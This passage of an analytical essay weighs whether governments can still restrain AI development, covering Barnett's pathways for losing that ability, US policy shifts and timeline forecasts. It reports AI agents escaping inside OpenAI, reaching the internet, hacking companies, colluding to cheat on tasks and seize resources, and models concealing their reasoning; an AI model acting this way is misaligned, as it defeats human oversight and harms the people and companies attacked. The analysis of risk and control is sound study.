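Some insiders think these problems are fixable, and others want companies to stop training new models. Anyone who asks a company to stop must think it still can, so most of these statements are warnings rather than claims that it is already too late. One researcher told Mills that "if we continue" making models much smarter, they will be able to trick us.

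The employees' fears deserve more weight than the same fears from a campaigner, since many of the employees would presumably lose money if their employers stopped releasing models. But the sources are anonymous, and a reader can't tell how many of their colleagues disagree. They have also been watching the same few models, so the two dozen of them provide far fewer independent signals.

### The world and the 2024 plan

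The April series compared the situation with the plan its writer thought the AI safety community was following in 2024. A plan can fail without the window closing, so it helps to separate reasons about the world from reasons about the plan.

| Reason for pessimism in April 2026 | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Companies' voluntary safety commitments seem unlikely to hold | Both: companies really did weaken them, and the plan relied on them |
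| AI is advancing quickly | The world |
| Ambitious technical research has mostly not paid off | Mostly the plan, though it also leaves the world without a solution |
| Most of the community's talent works at Anthropic | The community |
| The US administration opposes "AI safety" | The world, but only one government |

The commitments in the first row were meant to make companies test their models and halt development if they found dangerous abilities. According to *Have we already lost?*, most companies adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, xAI may already have broken its own, and Anthropic has since relaxed the policy it pioneered. This is good evidence that companies won't restrain themselves individually, but much weaker evidence about whether a law could restrain them all.

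The evidence on speed came partly from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In March 2025, METR found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was growing exponentially, and the trend held or accelerated over the following year. The writer concluded that nobody could rule out the automation of nearly all coding by 2028. That shortens the time available to everyone, including people unaware of the 2024 plan.

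The research in the third row included attempts to work out what the internal parts of a model do. None of these programmes had achieved a major success. Like the failure of other plans, this is only weak evidence that the safety window has closed.

Readers challenged the fourth reason. One called it an exaggeration, and another thought it false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. A third explained that outsiders struggle with technical work because most of the worrying behaviour doesn't appear in small models and the large companies don't publish everything they find. The window may therefore have closed for researchers outside those companies while remaining open for those inside.

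### Reasons for answering no

The third part of *Have we already lost?* argued that people respond more reasonably to a concrete danger than to an abstract one, and that rapid progress had made the danger concrete. For example, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Nearly everyone in AI would also oppose the deliberate release of a system that might kill them. The American public distrusted the technology, though mainly because of jobs and electricity. Most of the government institutes and company safety teams that were new in 2024 still existed.

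The writer also thought that American hostility had made European governments more willing to act against the United States if they became convinced of the danger. A commenter asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company. The commenter's own partial answer was that the Netherlands could slow the growth of computing power by refusing to cooperate, because Taiwan makes chips with Dutch equipment.

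Two of the reasons were new since 2024. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, which revived plans that depended on a cautious company being in the lead. This is good news only for people who trust Anthropic. It also has the same weakness as some of the reasons for pessimism, because it concerns the prospects of one community's plan.

The other new reason was that improvised safety methods had worked for longer than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning was fairly honest, and nobody had seen them coherently pursue goals of their own or sabotage a laboratory. Within months this argument had become much harder to defend. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to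 cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Yudkowsky and his colleagues are committed campaigners and their account is vivid, but Mills also mentions the attack on the AI company Hugging Face and reports that advanced models conceal their reasoning.

The April answer was therefore partly based on facts that soon changed. But several of the other reasons never depended on models behaving well. Voters can still demand a law, and the Dutch government can still withhold machines. The changed facts therefore don't establish that the answer should now be yes.

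### What governments would need in order to stop

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide it is too dangerous. The question doesn't depend on any community's plan. Barnett wants governments to keep "the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions", whether or not they ever use it. Barnett thus specifies who would act and by what means, which most claims that a window has closed leave out.

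Under the proposal, countries would ban any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing power. They would also move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the limit ineffective, and let rivals check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

The controls apply to training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

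Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this ability, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Methods of fooling chip monitors |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new ways of building or running AI | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
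| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |
| **Total** | **5** | **6** | **4** |

More efficient algorithms are an example of something almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a better method. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that inspectors ignore clusters of 100 chips or fewer. The model will fit on an unmonitored cluster once training is 1,000 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and the chips and the training time stay the same, that takes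 this many years:

t = ln(1,000) / ln(g)

The time is 6.3 years if g is 3 and 1.7 years if g is 60. Governments could extend it by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would have to inspect many more buildings.

The spread of AI chips is difficult to reverse because a government that wanted them back would have to find them first. Most of the world's AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, but smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips more widely. NVIDIA's chief scientist told senators that the genie was out of the bottle because algorithms are public. According to Barnett, he was right about the algorithms, but governments can still count most of the chips.

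Leaders who refuse inspections can later change their minds. As a precedent, Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments. Barnett gives reasons for many of them but no probabilities, and another analyst might rate several pathways differently. The label "reversible" can also be too reassuring. Barnett marks 8 of the other 14 pathways as ones that could directly cause a dangerous model to be developed, and two of those eight, refusing inspections and fooling chip monitors, are reversible. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but by then a rival may have trained a model that nobody can prove has been deleted.

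Barnett and Soares both work at MIRI. Their positions are consistent, since one gives up on technical safeguards and the other thinks political ones are still available. But MIRI campaigns for governments to halt AI, so it has an incentive to conclude that they still can, and readers should discount that conclusion a little.

### No reliable indicator

Barnett writes that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained it. He concludes that governments should act now rather than wait for evidence that may come too late.

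Whether this follows depends on what acting costs. Let q be the probability that the window has already closed, and h the chance that, if it is open, it will close in the coming year unless governments act. Let V be the value of keeping the ability to restrain AI, and s the expected saving from waiting a year, during which people might learn that the measure is unnecessary. If acting now would keep the window open, it is better than waiting when

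(1 − q) × h × V > s

Suppose V is 40, an invented figure. Keeping a register of chips takes few resources, so waiting might save only 0.2. If the window is certainly open, governments should start the register now as long as the chance of losing the window this year is above 0.5%. If the window is 90% likely to have closed already, the chance of losing it this year, assuming it is still open, has to be above 5%. A complete halt to AI development would sacrifice much more. If waiting saves 20 and the window is certainly open, governments should halt now only if the chance of losing it this year exceeds 50%. If the window is 90% likely to have closed, a halt now would not be justified even if a window that was still open were certain to close this year.

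So the lack of an indicator supports measures that require little sacrifice and keep a choice available. It gives much less support to measures that would mean a large loss if the danger turned out to be small. Most of Barnett's recommendations are of the first kind: tracking chips, keeping chip manufacture concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, learning what companies' models can do, and talking to China.

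This uncertainty also makes it harder to be confident that it is already too late. If nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, a pessimist can't know that the world already has that many. The estimates of when the Atlantic circulation might collapse were also too uncertain to rule out either an early date or a very late one.

Both kinds of confidence are weak, but not quite equally. Some closures would be obvious afterwards. If a company published a model that could design a biological weapon, and thousands of people downloaded it, everyone would know that one of Barnett's almost irreversible events had happened. There is also direct evidence that a window is still open, because researchers can see that most AI computing power is still in large data centres. Like a scan after a stroke, this shows that something the remedy needs is still there, but not how long it will last.

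The hardest case is a dangerous model that exists but has not been released. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. A pessimist can reasonably suspect that such a model exists, given what employees told Mills and how much research AI already does for its makers. If one does, governments would have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them, and could never be sure that nobody had copied one. That would be a serious loss, but a government that knew which few companies held the model would still be far better placed than one facing thousands of unknown owners.

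### The turn in Washington

The April series treated the US administration's hostility as a reason for doom. Less than two months later, the administration changed course. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June and a national security memorandum of 6 June as signs of a more cautious approach, though both are also meant to speed up the adoption of AI. Within days, on 12 June, the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This reopened a window, or showed that it had never closed, because a government that people had given up on used its power over a leading company.

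The White House accord of 29 September is harder to judge. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, with four points centred on independent audits and internal controls. Before its release, Gold and Talcott (2026) asked in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* how anyone would enforce it. President Trump also used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

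The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise on supervision is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes it as saying that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

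So far the accord has done very little to reopen the window. Barnett suggests outside audits as one way for governments to learn about dangerous models in time, and six companies will soon be paying for some. But the agreement is voluntary and gives nobody the power to stop a release, and a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. A better test will come when an auditor objects to something a company wants to do. The data centres that Trump supported could make later restraint easier, because they keep chips in large buildings that inspectors can find, or harder, because they give investors more to lose if progress stops.

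Companies have held back for short periods without any such agreement. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if abilities outran safety work. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the most powerful cybersecurity functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The episode counts against the claim that voluntary commitments never affect anything, but the delay was short and the product went ahead, which is roughly what someone who made that claim would expect.

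### Elections, declarations and faster progress

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI seemed to have decided few votes and any bill would still need President Trump's signature. The elections support the April series' observation that voters want AI under control for everyday reasons. A law written to protect jobs or children might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so campaigners worried about that risk still have to persuade the new Congress to address it.

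The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security reopened the safety window mostly in appearance. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Barnett expects any workable system of restraint to start with an agreement between the United States and China, and the Paris Call brings that agreement no closer. The shared alerts may be useful, since governments can respond only to incidents they hear about.

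Meanwhile, the technology has kept improving. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, now expects an AI to match the staff of an AI laboratory in 2027. It says that "we're in a very bad position" if this happens (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Such progress leaves less time for every remedy and contributes directly to the more efficient algorithms that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse.

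But a mathematical proof by an AI system can't show that governments have lost the power to restrict the companies that own the system. Progress in AI has also made the danger easier to believe in. Fortune (2026) reports that a warning about AI that Jacob Coxon posted in September passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's nearly identical message when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Views are a poor measure of political will, but anyone who decided in 2024 that the public would never listen has reason to reconsider.

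### Which means still fit the time left

Forecasts of the time left have moved back and forth. In August 2025, Soares said that time had run out. Shortly before, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two contributors to "AI 2027", had told Wong that they expected superintelligence later than they had before. Towards the end of that year, Jeffrey Ladish said "Thank God we have more time" in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. By November 2026, people in the same circles were expecting superintelligence sooner than ever. Someone whose claim that the window had closed depended only on a forecast date would have had to withdraw it in late 2025 and make it again a year later.

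A more useful response to a short forecast is to ask which actions can still work in time. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He infers that in many cases where the leading company fails to make its systems safe, only a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent catastrophe. He thinks most people in non-technical AI safety roles are working on projects that will produce results too late. He advises them either to press AI companies to slow down on their own or to lobby California's government. He thinks lobbying in Washington would be worthwhile if an incident occurred that was about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

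If Jurkovic's forecast is right, this advice is sensible, because it rules out some approaches and directs people to others. But the forecast may be wrong, and a field that moved entirely to 12-month projects would have nothing ready if it turned out to have ten years. Jurkovic himself wants some people to continue technical work on alignment and control. He may also be too quick to put federal lobbying last. He makes it conditional on an incident far worse than any so far, but the elections had just changed who will write federal law.

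Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", describes an option that people dismissed too early. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), he recalls that until about 2023 the AI safety community thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely. It prepared instead for a race in which the leading companies would stop together near the end, for as long as their lead over the others lasted, and use that time for safety research. After ChatGPT caught the public's attention, a worldwide pause looked more likely than the community had expected, and it put more work into the idea.

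Alexander now worries about the opposite mistake. Some campaigners want cautious companies to stop at once, and their employees to resign, even if rivals carry on. He thinks this would destroy the backup plan while adding little or nothing to the chance of a pause. His critics could reply that a backup plan gives companies an excuse to keep racing. That is a real drawback, but by his account the community has already misjudged which option was realistic, and that is a good reason to keep both.

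Even if every attempt to pause AI development failed, some people would not conclude that it was too late. In *Against Desperation*, Seru (2026) expects no meaningful slowdown and thinks that AI that can outperform leading human experts will probably arrive within three years without being aligned as its makers intend. Many of her colleagues think humanity loses at that point. Seru disagrees because she thinks people might live well alongside such minds, and she criticizes current safety practice for treating them as enemies. Her hope depends on how those systems would choose to behave, and there is little evidence about that. Still, she has identified an assumption in the closure claim, that a system nobody controls must be a disaster.

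### People who doubt the danger

People who think AI won't threaten humanity see no safety window that could close. The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of the threat since at least 2018. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes the ordinary work of making AI safe from predictions of doom, and ridicules the passage of "AI 2027" in which machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. The computer scientist Deborah Raji told Wong that the idea of self-improving models that become conscious "is just not congruent with the reality of how these systems operate". In her view, an AI system in a hospital or a school is dangerous because of its shortcomings.

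Other critics object to who is telling the story. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the story draws attention away from data centres and military uses while executives grow rich. The writer Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls it a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products seem more powerful than they are.

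A frightening story can help a company sell its product, so it is reasonable to discount an executive who tells one. There is less reason to discount employees who want their employer to stop training models, or researchers with nothing to sell. Wennerberg assumes that safety researchers mean what they say. He cites Buck Shlegeris, who gives perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will end normal life for people within a year, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These numbers are judgments rather than measurements, and the researchers' sincerity doesn't make them accurate.

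A sceptic's doubt changes the calculation but does not always reverse the result. If the 40 in the example above assumed that the danger was real, someone who gives the danger a 5% chance should replace it with 2. If the window were certainly open, the cheap register of chips would then be worth starting now only if the chance of losing the window this year were above 10%, instead of 0.5%. Someone with Pinker's views could reasonably reject even the register. Critics who worry about present harms have their own reasons to want some of the same measures. A government that knows where the chips are, and what companies' models do, is also better able to deal with data centres and automated weapons.

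### People who fear stopping too soon

Others accept that there is a danger but think controlling AI too early would be worse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI advances because computers steadily improve and investors keep increasing their spending. That spending depends on momentum and could end if investors lost confidence. In its view, a pause would therefore probably make investment collapse, perhaps permanently. It also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, since everyone alive would eventually die without it.

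This is also an argument from a closing window, though the thing at risk is the chance to build superintelligence. It turns on how likely a pause is to become permanent. Let a future in which superintelligence goes well be worth 100, extinction 0, and a future without superintelligence 10. Suppose that building it now carries a 20% risk of extinction, which makes building now worth 80. A pause reduces the risk to 5%, but there is a probability w that nobody ever resumes. Pausing is then worth

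10 × w + 95 × (1 − w) = 95 − 85 × w

Building now is better only if w is above about 18%. If a future without superintelligence is worth 70, because people could still live well and cure many diseases, w has to be above 60%.

The fear of a permanent stop seems exaggerated. Investment in AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but recovered both times. The biologists who postponed their recombinant DNA experiments resumed most of them soon after the Asilomar meeting. wolajacy also expects computers to keep improving after investors leave, in which case a later generation could build the same systems more cheaply. A delay of decades would still be a heavy loss for people who are old or ill now and might have been cured.

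The objection is much weaker against Barnett's proposals, because a company can register its chips and report its models' abilities while it keeps training them. Investors might still sell if they saw the register as the first step towards a ban.
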